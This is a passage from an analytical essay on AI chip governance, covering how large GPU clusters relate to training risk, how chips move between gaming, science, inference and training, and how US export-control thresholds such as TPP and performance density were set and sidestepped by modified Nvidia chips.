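An owner could finish sooner by using more chips. In theory, about 111,000 H100s would finish in 30 days and about 334,000 in ten. Some of the gain would be lost as the cluster grew, though Meta's share of peak speed fell only from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 chips to 16,384. However, Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models have grown longer by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, presumably because waiting is cheaper than buying more chips.

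The three months also assume that the owner starts from nothing. During a run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so that a hardware failure doesn't erase all their work. An owner could do part of the run in one place and finish it somewhere else from a checkpoint. An owner who already has finished weights doesn't need to train, and can run the model as soon as the file loads. So the warning time could be anything from months to minutes depending on which files the owner has, and an inspector can't learn that by looking at the chips.

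### The case that use is everything

Opponents of strict chip controls make a good point that nuclear inspectors only need to follow uranium as far as the reactor. Uranium in large quantities is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and although electricity has many uses, inspectors don't need to monitor them.

Controls on AI chips apply directly to a general-purpose technology. To find out whether a data centre is doing forbidden work, somebody has to look at the work, and most of it belongs to people who have done nothing wrong. Controls as strict as those on uranium would therefore intrude on everyone who uses the chips and give a great deal of power to whoever ran the controls. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through chips, accept much of this and describe monitoring what chips compute as "likely unacceptably intrusive in the international context with current techniques".

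The argument works best against a rule that covers every chip. A university department with 64 H100s would need about 143 years for a run of 10^26 operations, so inspectors looking for such runs could leave it alone. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing for similar reasons. The argument is much harder to answer for a large commercial data centre, which might be doing a forbidden run in one hall and handling hospital records in the next.

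The AI Frontiers guest essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and rejects the nuclear framework altogether. It makes a similar point about generality, noting that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy while AI has applications in almost every sector. It also argues that no input to AI can be withheld from buyers as plutonium can. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may in time make equivalents.

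Like Huang's remark about Chinese chips, that second claim is about whether controls would work, not where the danger lies. It is also weaker than it looks, because the essay treats plutonium and enriched uranium as scarce minerals, when plutonium is made in reactors and uranium ore is fairly common. The facilities that turn them into bomb material are scarce, but chips are at least as easy to withhold on that basis. Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas some steps in chip-making depend on a single company.

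The essay argues that AI's strategic value rises gradually. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas a somewhat better AI model gives its owner a somewhat larger advantage. Plutonium also has a physical threshold, its critical mass. Chip clusters have no similar threshold, so any limit on their size would be one that negotiators chose for convenience.

The writers accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, might give whoever built it first a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues build their whole strategy around that possibility. Much of the disagreement over chips is about whether anyone will gain such a lead.

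### The case from quantity

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that computing power largely determines what a model can do. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between the computation that went into a model and its scores on standard tests, and they add that the relationship has held while computation grew by a factor of 10^15. If that is right, a large cluster poses a danger that doesn't depend on what it is computing now, because its owner could use it to make a powerful model.

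A correlation over such a range needs careful interpretation. The developers who spend the most on computation also tend to have the best engineers and the most data, which explain part of the correlation. Tests of general ability also do not measure danger.

Meta's work gives better evidence, because its researchers varied the computation while keeping the rest of the method broadly the same. They trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, and used the results to predict how a model trained with nearly four thousand times as much computation as the largest of these would do on a multiple-choice science test. The prediction was only slightly too low. So once a developer has a working method, the amount of computation does predict general ability quite well.

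This supports a worry about idle clusters. Suppose a state owns 37,000 H100s and uses them for weather forecasts, or leaves them idle. It has done nothing wrong, but it could train a model using 10^26 operations in about three months if its engineers have the program and data ready. Switching chips between jobs is ordinary practice. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces a passage in which the Chinese company DeepSeek says it moves chips from its chatbot to research and training at night, when fewer people use the service.

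The IAEA reasons in the same way about plutonium when it assumes that the owner has already prepared everything else a bomb needs. That assumption is harder to justify for a cluster, because chips have far more uses than plutonium. It still has some basis, since a state without a large cluster can't train a model of that size in any reasonable time unless it rents chips.

Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls, make two points that weaken the argument from quantity. They warn that small, specialised models may have dangerous abilities, which a limit on large clusters would miss. They also expect better algorithms and chips to reduce the computing power needed for any given ability, so controls may affect when people get an ability more than whether they get it. The critical mass of a bare ball of plutonium-239 has not changed since 1945, but the number of chips needed to train a model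 of a given ability keeps falling, so a treaty limit on chips would need regular revision.

### Weights after the run

Once a model is trained, the danger can spread beyond the chips that trained it. A 750-gigabyte model file takes ten minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Whoever receives the copy can run the model on a single server without repeating the tens of millions of chip-hours used to train it, even if the original cluster is dismantled.

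Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat weights as a separate problem that needs its own security measures. Anyone who has the weights can use the model without its developer's supervision, remove its safeguards, and train it further for harmful work. They regard public release as irreversible. They also doubt that AI companies could protect weights from a superpower's spies without severely hampering their own work, and propose a lower standard, good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. For models as capable as an expert virologist, they want states to agree to ban the release of weights. Such a ban would apply regardless of which chips had produced the weights.

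This suggests that uranium is a poor comparison for chips. Sastry and colleagues offer a better one, in which a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. A data centre turns data into a model that may be harmless or dangerous, just as a plant may enrich uranium to a low or high level. Inspectors care about centrifuges because they can make bomb material, though they are not bomb material themselves. The comparison also explains how a dangerous product can leave a plant while the machines stay in place.

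Model weights differ from fissile material because they can be copied any number of times at almost no cost. A thief who takes 25 kg of highly enriched uranium has only that 25 kg, and a second thief would need to find more. Bomb designs can be copied too, but Sastry and colleagues point out that a design has often proved insufficient, since its owner must still obtain the material and learn to build the weapon. Someone with moderate skill in machine learning can use weights with a small fraction of the hardware needed to train them.

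Chips still matter after a model's weights have leaked because, as Patel told Huang, more chips can run more copies. If each copy needs an eight-chip server, a thief with one server can run one copy, which may be enough to help with a single terrible project. The owner of 37,000 chips can run about 4,600. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both the ability of its AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. So a cluster may be dangerous both because it can train a model and because it can later run many copies of it.

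### How much of the claim survives

The claim that danger depends entirely on use is close to correct for a single chip. One H100 can't train a large model in any useful time, and it has no physical property that marks it as dangerous. Its owner may well be using it to sequence genomes, so finding it should hardly change an inspector's opinion.

The claim that a chip's danger depends only on what it computes is too strong for tens of thousands of chips. Their number and type set a rough upper limit on the model their owner could train within a few months and on how many copies could then run at once. Because the owner has this capacity even while the chips are idle, inspectors have a reason to know where large clusters are, as they know where enrichment plants are. But the capacity isn't evidence that the owner has broken a rule, since an ordinary chatbot service with the same chips has it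 too.

The claim also leaves out what happens after the computation. Sealing all 37,000 chips the day after a forbidden training run ended would delay the owner's next model but would not affect the one already trained.

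## How easily does a chip move between gaming, science, inference and training?

Fungibility, the ease with which a chip moves from one use to another, affects how much an inspector can conclude from having once seen a cluster do harmless work. Some changes of use take only a typed command, others require a workshop with soldering equipment, and a few hardly work at all.

### The shared arithmetic

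Games, weather models and neural networks all spend much of their time multiplying numbers by set factors and adding up the results. Suppose a game turns a spaceship on the screen. For each corner of the ship, the program computes

new x = a × x + b × y + c × z + d

where x, y and z give the corner's old position and a, b, c and d describe the turn. It finds the new y and z in the same way, and repeats this for every corner of every object in the scene.

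A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours'. In a toy version, a cell's new temperature is 0.6 times its current temperature plus 0.1 times that of each of four neighbours. If the cell is at 10°C and the neighbours are at 14, 12, 10 and 8°C, its new temperature is 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 44 = 10.4°C.

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, makes a simple adjustment to the sum, and passes on the result.

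Within one step of any of these jobs, most of the calculations don't depend on each other, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen powerful cores, while Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has more than 21,000 simple ones.

Games and simulations do much more comparing, sorting and looking things up than neural networks, which do little besides multiply and add. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a proposal from the research organisation RAND to use this difference by measuring the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-and-add.

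Modern Nvidia GPUs contain circuits called tensor cores that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Gaming cards have them too, because games now use neural networks to sharpen the picture, which means the card runs AI inference during play. NVIDIA (2026) lists an update to the software that does this among its gaming news for the quarter to January 2026.

### From gaming to AI

The modern AI boom began on gaming cards. In 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described a network, now known as AlexNet, that names the object in a photograph. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used gaming cards to train it on 1.2 million labelled pictures. In that year's image-recognition contest, a version of AlexNet left the right answer out of its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep-learning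 era to this early use of GPUs for training.

Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so the three researchers put half of it on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. They adjusted this pattern until communication was an acceptable share of the work. They wrote that the size of the network was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to wait for training.

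AlexNet's training run was tiny by present standards. A GTX 580 does at most about 1.6 × 10^12 operations a second, so the two that trained it could have done no more than about 1.6 × 10^18 in six days. A run of 10^26 operations is about 60 million times larger.

Gaming cards still end up in AI work, most visibly in China, where American export rules limit sales of data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes a factory that a Chinese forum user visited in 2023, where workers moved the processor and memory from RTX 4090 gaming cards to new circuit boards.

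TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* explains the purpose of the conversion. A gaming card has a bulky three-fan cooler and often an awkwardly placed power plug, so it doesn't fit well in a server. The factory in TechRadar's video used robotic arms and automated soldering to move the parts to slimmer boards with a fan that suits a rack. The processor works exactly as it did before the conversion.

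More footage appeared in October 2026. *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes hundreds of converted cards, apparently with the standard 32 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* includes a guess that factories convert thousands every day, but the evidence for that is thin. Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* notes that nobody has independently verified the footage in full, and that the number of cards, their origin and their buyers are unknown.

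A better indication of scale comes from the Financial Times, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million such cards for AI in a year, to make up a shortfall of nearly 1.5 million AI chips. Most were RTX 5090s and two workstation models. (The article calls the cards compliant with American export controls, which is odd for the RTX 5090, since Nvidia doesn't officially sell it in China.)

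If those million cards averaged half as many operations a second as an RTX 5090, together they would match the peak speed of about 210,000 H100s. That is several times the 37,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. But the cards are spread across many companies, and the newspaper says they suit simpler work such as prefilling, the stage in which a model reads the user's question before it starts to answer.

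Cards also move the other way. According to Tech Critter, a small trade site relaying the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, Chinese data centres refurbished idle RTX 4090D cards in 2025 and sold them as new. The cards had 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the standard amount, so somebody had already overcome one of the gaming card's main limits by soldering on more memory.

### What the differences cost in a large run

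VietTimes' *Trung Quốc tìm cách qua mặt Mỹ để sở hữu chip* reasonably objects that refitting RTX 5090s adds computing power but doesn't produce the equivalent of a professional AI cluster, because data-centre chips have larger and faster memory and dedicated links. The table gives figures for these features, using the makers' published peak speeds. The last column covers the first chip from Groq, an American company that designs chips only for inference.

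| | RTX 5090 (gaming) | H100 (data centre, 2022) | B300 (data centre, 2025) | First Groq chip (inference only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 419 | 989 | 2,250 | 188 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 80 | 288 | 0.23 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.8 | 3.35 | 8 | 80 |
| Link to neighbouring chips, both directions (gigabytes per second) | 128, through the ordinary computer slot | 900 | 1,800 | its own dedicated links |
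| Chips needed just to hold Llama 3.1 405B during training | 203 | 81 | 23 | about 28,000 |

The bottom row is calculated from the roughly 16 bytes that software commonly stores for each weight during training: the weight itself, a more precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. For Meta's model with 405 billion weights, that comes to about 6.5 terabytes, not counting working space.

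Limited memory doesn't rule out training on gaming cards, because two hundred cards is a small fraction of the tens of thousands that a large run needs anyway. But engineers must cut the model into more pieces, which constantly need each other's results. Much of the disadvantage of small memory is therefore extra traffic between cards.

The gaming card is weakest at moving data between chips. The RTX 5090 has no dedicated link, and the ordinary slot carries about a seventh of what an H100's links do. Suppose a server of H100s spends a tenth of its time moving numbers between chips. With links seven times slower, that traffic would take seven-tenths of the job's original time, and the whole job would take 60% longer. Engineers can reduce the loss by sending less data, as AlexNet's designers did. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with less than half the link speed,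 so good engineers can clearly work around slow links between data-centre chips.

Memory bandwidth matters less for training than its place in such lists suggests. The RTX 5090's memory delivers about half as much data per second as an H100's, but the card also does less than half as much arithmetic, so it gets slightly more data per operation. Bandwidth becomes the main limit when a model generates text, because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. To address this, the Groq chip keeps a very small, extremely fast memory on the processor itself, but it then takes thousands of chips to hold a large model.

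How easily a chip moves between uses depends partly on the numerical precision each use needs. Games mostly use 32-bit numbers and AI training mostly uses 16-bit or smaller ones, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, handles both. Many scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. An RTX 5090 does only about 1.6 trillion 64-bit operations a second, against an H100's 34 trillion, so it is better suited to AI than to these simulations. Very low precision is also a problem for training. If a chip can store numbers only in steps of 0.01, a correction of 0.001 is lost to rounding and the model stops learning.

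Moving a chip between uses takes the least software work when the owner stays with one maker. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, runs on both its gaming and data-centre chips, and the Financial Times gives this as one reason why Chinese companies want Nvidia cards when they could buy Huawei's. In 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming-card software to forbid use in data centres, except for blockchain work, but there is no technical barrier to such use. The licence is unlikely to deter an owner who already plans to break an arms-control agreement.

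Together, these drawbacks are substantial but not prohibitive. If RTX 5090s reached the same 35% of peak speed that Meta got from its H100s, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 88,000 of them and draw about 50 megawatts, compared with 26 for the H100s. If slow links and small memories cut the share to 10%, which is a guess, the run would take about 307,000 cards and 176 megawatts. Only a state that couldn't get H100s would have a reason to consider this, and it would need a building that is harder to hide.

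### Science and AI on one machine

A chip can move between science and AI without being physically modified. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano runs a machine called Alps with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor. MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, produces its forecasts on Alps, some on a grid as fine as about one kilometre. Apertus, an open language model that the centre released in September 2025 with the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, was also trained on Alps.

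Apertus's developers trained its larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out the corrections to the weights. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold. The run used roughly 4,000 of the chips, and weather forecasting continued on its own part of the machine.

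Alps would not be much use for a secret frontier training run. With every chip working at 35% of peak speed, it would take about ten months to perform 10^26 operations, and the scientists who depend on it would notice they had lost access.

A few science machines are larger. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips that are roughly as fast as H100s at 16-bit arithmetic. At the same 35%, it could finish in about 76 days. The American government no longer tests nuclear weapons, and it built El Capitan mainly to simulate them. An inspector who examined the chips could not tell that the machine serves a weapons programme, or that it could also train a frontier AI model.

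NVIDIA (2026) says that 35 new supercomputers for AI and science are in development across Europe alone. Their owners, like those of Alps, mean to use them for both purposes, so an inspector will learn little by asking whether such a machine is "for" science.

### From cryptocurrency to AI

CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which three commodities traders founded to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned new coins by computing hashes, which are scrambled numbers, until one met a target. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, which left many GPUs without their main use. CoreWeave had by then moved into renting out GPUs, and at the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000. NVIDIA now lists it among the first partners running racks of its newest chips, the Vera Rubin generation. In February 2026, NVIDIA said the two companies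 were working towards more than 5 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030.

CoreWeave's move from cryptocurrency mining to AI involved less reuse of chips than it appears. The company grew by buying new data-centre chips, drawing on its experience of buying GPUs in bulk and keeping them powered and cool. Hashing is whole-number arithmetic with constant reads from memory, and the cards barely need to communicate, so miners often connected them with low-bandwidth cables that would severely slow a training run.

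Unlike GPUs, the processors used for Bitcoin mining can compute only one particular hash. An inspector who found a warehouse full of them could rule out AI training on those machines, which would be impossible with GPUs. The buildings are more adaptable. In 2024 the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to house CoreWeave's GPUs at its sites, since the power supply and land are just as useful for AI.

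### Inference and training

Training a model includes running it, because each example has to go through the model before the chips can correct the weights. This first step is the same calculation as inference, and by the rule of thumb used for Apertus it takes two of training's six operations per weight. The same chip can do both jobs well. In February 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the company's Grace Blackwell system "the king of inference", and six months later Nvidia announced that chips from the same Blackwell family had led every category of MLPerf Training, an industry speed test.

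A cluster built only for inference can be poor at large training runs, though. One server can run a finished copy of Llama 3.1 405B, so servers that answer users' questions need to exchange little data with each other, and the owner can save money on the network between them. A training run across thousands of chips needs that network. Inference companies also like to spread their chips over several cities to answer users faster.

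The distinction between inference and training is now breaking down because of reinforcement learning, a form of training that relies on inference. The model uses inference to attempt a problem, such as a programming task, many times. Another program checks which attempts work, and the developer's software then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Inference's share of the work depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip time. If the model writes a token and then trains on it once, writing takes two operations per weight and training six, so inference is a quarter of the operations. But chips run much less efficiently when writing text than when training, because they spend so much time waiting for memory. If they reach 10% of peak speed when writing and 35% when training, writing takes 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 units of chip time and training takes 6 ÷ 0.35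 ≈ 17, so inference takes more than half the chip time. Its share can be higher in real runs, since developers discard many attempts. The documentation of OpenRLHF, a widely used program for this kind of training, puts the share of time spent generating text at 80%.

AI companies have also been doing more reinforcement learning. xAI's charts for Grok 4, released in July 2025, showed about as much computation in reinforcement learning as in the original training on text. An inspector watching the chips during a reinforcement learning run would see them generating text much of the time, as they do when running a chatbot.

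Small training runs can matter too. DeepSeek reported using 512 H800 chips for about 12 days of reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 and an experimental forerunner. A company that runs a chatbot on tens of thousands of chips could fit a job of that size into the hours when demand is low. It would need a capable base model first, though, and training V3 had taken far more computation.

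Reinforcement learning also weakens two of the barriers described above. Because the attempts are independent, chips with slow links can produce them in different places and send back only the finished text, which is a small file. Prime Intellect showed this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it trained partly on volunteers' GPUs around the world. The chips also have to receive the updated weights, which limits how well this works for the biggest models. Even so, gaming cards are much better suited to producing attempts than to ordinary training.

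Chips that only do inference could contribute to training in the same way. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and now has an inference accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX, in full production. If a data centre contained only these chips, an inspector might reasonably conclude that nobody was adjusting weights there. But the inspector couldn't rule out that it played a part in training, because its chips might be generating millions of practice answers for a smaller group of GPUs elsewhere.

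### Which uses could hide a large run?

Nvidia's accounts show that data centres brought in $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue, about 93%, in the quarter to 26 July 2026. The share was again about 93% in the following quarter, at $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

The remaining 7% includes more than gaming. According to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026), Nvidia stopped reporting gaming separately from the quarter that ended in April 2026, and now combines it with workstation cards, car computers and some smaller lines under the name Edge Computing. The last separate gaming figure, for the quarter to January 2026, was $3.7 billion of Nvidia's $68.1 billion revenue, a little over 5%. Some products in the combined category also go into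 AI servers, including the workstation cards that Chinese companies have been buying.

Gamers own more computing power than revenue suggests, because gaming cards provide more of it per dollar. At its list price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 provides about 210 billion operations a second per dollar, compared with about 33 billion for an H100 at around $30,000. But gamers' cards are scattered across millions of homes, and nobody could connect them well enough for an ordinary training run.

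A cheat could still use the gaming market to buy the hardware. At list price, 88,000 RTX 5090s would cost about $176 million, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and a patient buyer could spread the purchases over several quarters and countries. (Shops now charge several times the list price, when they have cards in stock.) The purchases would be harder to explain once the cards were in one building, because gamers don't need 88,000 cards in a hall with a 50-megawatt power supply. A few companies stream games from data centres or render films on gaming cards, but those are much smaller businesses, and an inspector could ask for evidence of their customers.

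Science is a more convincing excuse for holding many chips, because a national laboratory has good reason to keep tens of thousands in one place. Ansari notes that power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics. But few science machines are that large, governments usually announce them, and outside researchers apply for time on them. An inspector could keep a list of these machines and ask their users whether their jobs had been running.

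Commercial AI data centres are by far the best place to hide a forbidden training run. They hold most of the chips, already connected and powered, and their owners have an ordinary reason to run them at full load all day. The run would also be surrounded by work that looks very similar.

### How AI computing divides between uses

Nobody publishes a reliable worldwide count of how much AI computing goes to inference, research and training, and the available estimates measure different things. David Patterson and colleagues at Google, in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), reported that inference took about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and training the rest. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated in February 2024 that about 40% of the company's data-centre revenue over the previous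 year was for inference. The consultancy Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that inference would make up about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023.

Google runs neural networks inside products with billions of users, so its high share so early isn't surprising. Nvidia's figure is an estimate of how customers use chips after buying them, and Deloitte's is a forecast. All these figures have in common is that inference is a large part of the total. The rising trend in Deloitte's figures is plausible because many more people use AI now than in 2023.

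Companies that develop frontier models divide their computing differently. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $2 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, smaller-scale tests of methods, and models that OpenAI never released.

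For an inspector, the experiments are probably a bigger problem than the chatbot. Serving users is a different activity from a large training run, even if the chips are the same, but experiments are themselves training runs. A developer doing hundreds of them can easily explain why a cluster trains models all year. To find the forbidden run, the inspector would have to work out which of many similar jobs was too large, or whether several that looked separate were parts of one.

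Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s and uses two-thirds of them for inference, the share Deloitte estimates for the whole industry. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would occupy 37,000 chips, about 7% of the total or 11% of the inference chips. Companies such as DeepSeek already reassign chips at night, so a shift of that size would not by itself look suspicious. The company might struggle to find 37,000 inference chips in one place with a good enough network. Taking them from research would be easier because the network there is already suitable, though they would make up 22% of the research chips.

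Reinforcement learning makes the division between inference and training uncertain. When a model writes a million practice answers that its developer will train on, the chip time could reasonably be counted as either. A treaty that limited training but not inference would have to specify how to classify this work.

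## Can a rule pick out the dangerous chips by their specifications?

A regulator who can't rely on what owners say about their chips may go by the chips' speed instead, which is listed on the datasheet and stays the same whatever program the owner loads. The United States has done this since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, began restricting sales to China of AI chips above a certain performance level.

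Export officials deciding whether a chip may leave the country and treaty inspectors interpreting a chip they have found both need a marker. A marker is a property they can check that shows an item is of the controlled kind. American export rules are the longest-running test so far of such a marker for AI chips.

### How the score works

The American marker is Total Processing Performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

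TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number that the chip multiplies. If a chip works with several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The faster speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros don't count.

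The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half the size, so its TPP is the same. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card in 2022, does about 165 trillion 16-bit steps a second, so its TPP is 2 × 165 × 16, or about 5,300. Three RTX 4090s have about the same TPP as one H100.

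The table gives scores for the main chips in this history, calculated from the makers' figures. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The last two columns show whether each chip exceeds the thresholds that BIS set in 2022 and 2023, including chips released later.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Over the 2022 line? | Over the 2023 line? |
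|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 8.7 | 64 | 1.0 | No | Yes, but sellers need only give notice |
| RTX 4090D | 4,700 | 7.7 | 64 | 1.0 | No | No |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

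One advantage of TPP for a treaty is that it can measure any company's chips. A chart in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the American think tank Institute for Progress, places Chinese processors from Biren and Huawei on the same scale as Nvidia's.

A chip's performance score is a weaker marker than gamma rays because BIS bases it on the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its brochures. An inspector holding a chip would have to identify the model or run a test to learn the score, and the manufacturer can change the score with each new model.

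### October 2022: speed and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first required a licence only for chips that scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the previous two years, narrowly met both conditions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the restrictions by pointing to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which directs civilian technology towards the armed forces.

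Within about a month, Nvidia had a replacement that it could sell to Chinese customers without a licence. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 Nvidia added the H800, an H100 with its links slowed in the same way, which also needed no licence.

Nvidia had broken no rule, since BIS had published exactly which chips it would let through. The flaw was that the rule exempted any chip below either the limit for processing speed or the limit for links between chips, however far it exceeded the other. The H800 scored more than three times the limit for speed but had slow links, and DeepSeek was still able to train V3 on it. The RTX 4090, which went on sale that same October, also exceeded the speed limit but was exempt because gaming cards have no dedicated links.

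The 2022 rules also covered supercomputers, which BIS defined by the performance and size of the assembled machine. The machine had to be capable of 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres by 15 with a four-metre ceiling. About 3,000 H100s would qualify if they fitted in that space. Exporters needed a licence even for ordinary parts if they knew the parts were for such a machine in China.

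A limit on whole computers targets the danger more closely than a test of single chips, because only large groups of chips can train large models. It is also harder to enforce. One company objected that an owner could buy a computer below the limit and quietly enlarge it later with parts from another supplier. BIS replied that it expected sellers to act on information they received in the normal course of business, which would do little to stop a careful buyer. Another commenter pointed out that Chinese customers could rent computing power in other countries, and BIS said it was still considering how to respond.

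### October 2023: density and the data-centre test

A year later BIS acknowledged that some unrestricted chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It removed the link condition, so slow links no longer exempted a chip, and added performance density as a criterion.

The density limit was meant to stop chipmakers from avoiding the TPP limit of 4,800 by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a chipmaker divided the A100's design into three chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 on 275 square millimetres of silicon. Each would be far below 4,800, yet a customer who bought three would have the same total TPP as one A100. The density of each small chip would be 1,664 ÷ 275, or about 6.05, the same as the A100's. BIS set its density limit at 5.92, so the small chips would need a licence too.

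The rules for data-centre chips then looked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, and BIS normally refuses |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, and BIS normally refuses |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

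These rules would have covered a growing number of gaming graphics cards, so BIS exempted chips that were "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and scored less than 4,800. Exporting a gaming chip that scored above 4,800 required only advance notice.

The RTX 4090 was above that limit. Within weeks of the new rules taking effect, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D in China with about a tenth of the processor's cores switched off, which reduced its TPP to 4,700. The 4090D's density of 7.7 would have put a data-centre chip in the strictest class, so it was unrestricted only because it was a gaming card.

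Nvidia's L40S shows how much depends on the data-centre label. It uses the same processor design as the RTX 4090, with more memory and a cooler meant for servers. Its TPP is only about a tenth higher, yet the L40S needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse, while a seller could ship an RTX 4090 if BIS didn't object within 25 days.

BIS started with a test based only on hardware, found that it covered too many harmless chips, and brought intended use back in. But the "designed or marketed" criterion depends on the seller's intentions, which don't determine how buyers use the chips. Chinese companies have reportedly bought large numbers of the exempt gaming cards for AI.

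Onni Aarne and James Petrie (2025) take a more favorable view in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, arguing that the 2023 definition covered the relevant chips because people who had been getting around the rules legally turned to smuggling. That is reasonable evidence that the definition covered the H100 and its close relatives, since people have little reason to smuggle chips they can buy openly. But Nvidia could still openly sell China a chip that was very good at something other than training.

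### The H20: strong at a different job

Nvidia began selling the H20 in China in 2024. It uses the same silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which notice was required, and its density of 2.9 is below the other limit of 3.2. BIS calculates density by dividing TPP by an area that includes the disabled parts of the processor, so switching off circuits lowers both figures.

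The H20 would be a poor choice for a large training run. If the chips ran at 35% of peak speed, completing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 248,000 H20s, compared with 37,000 H100s.

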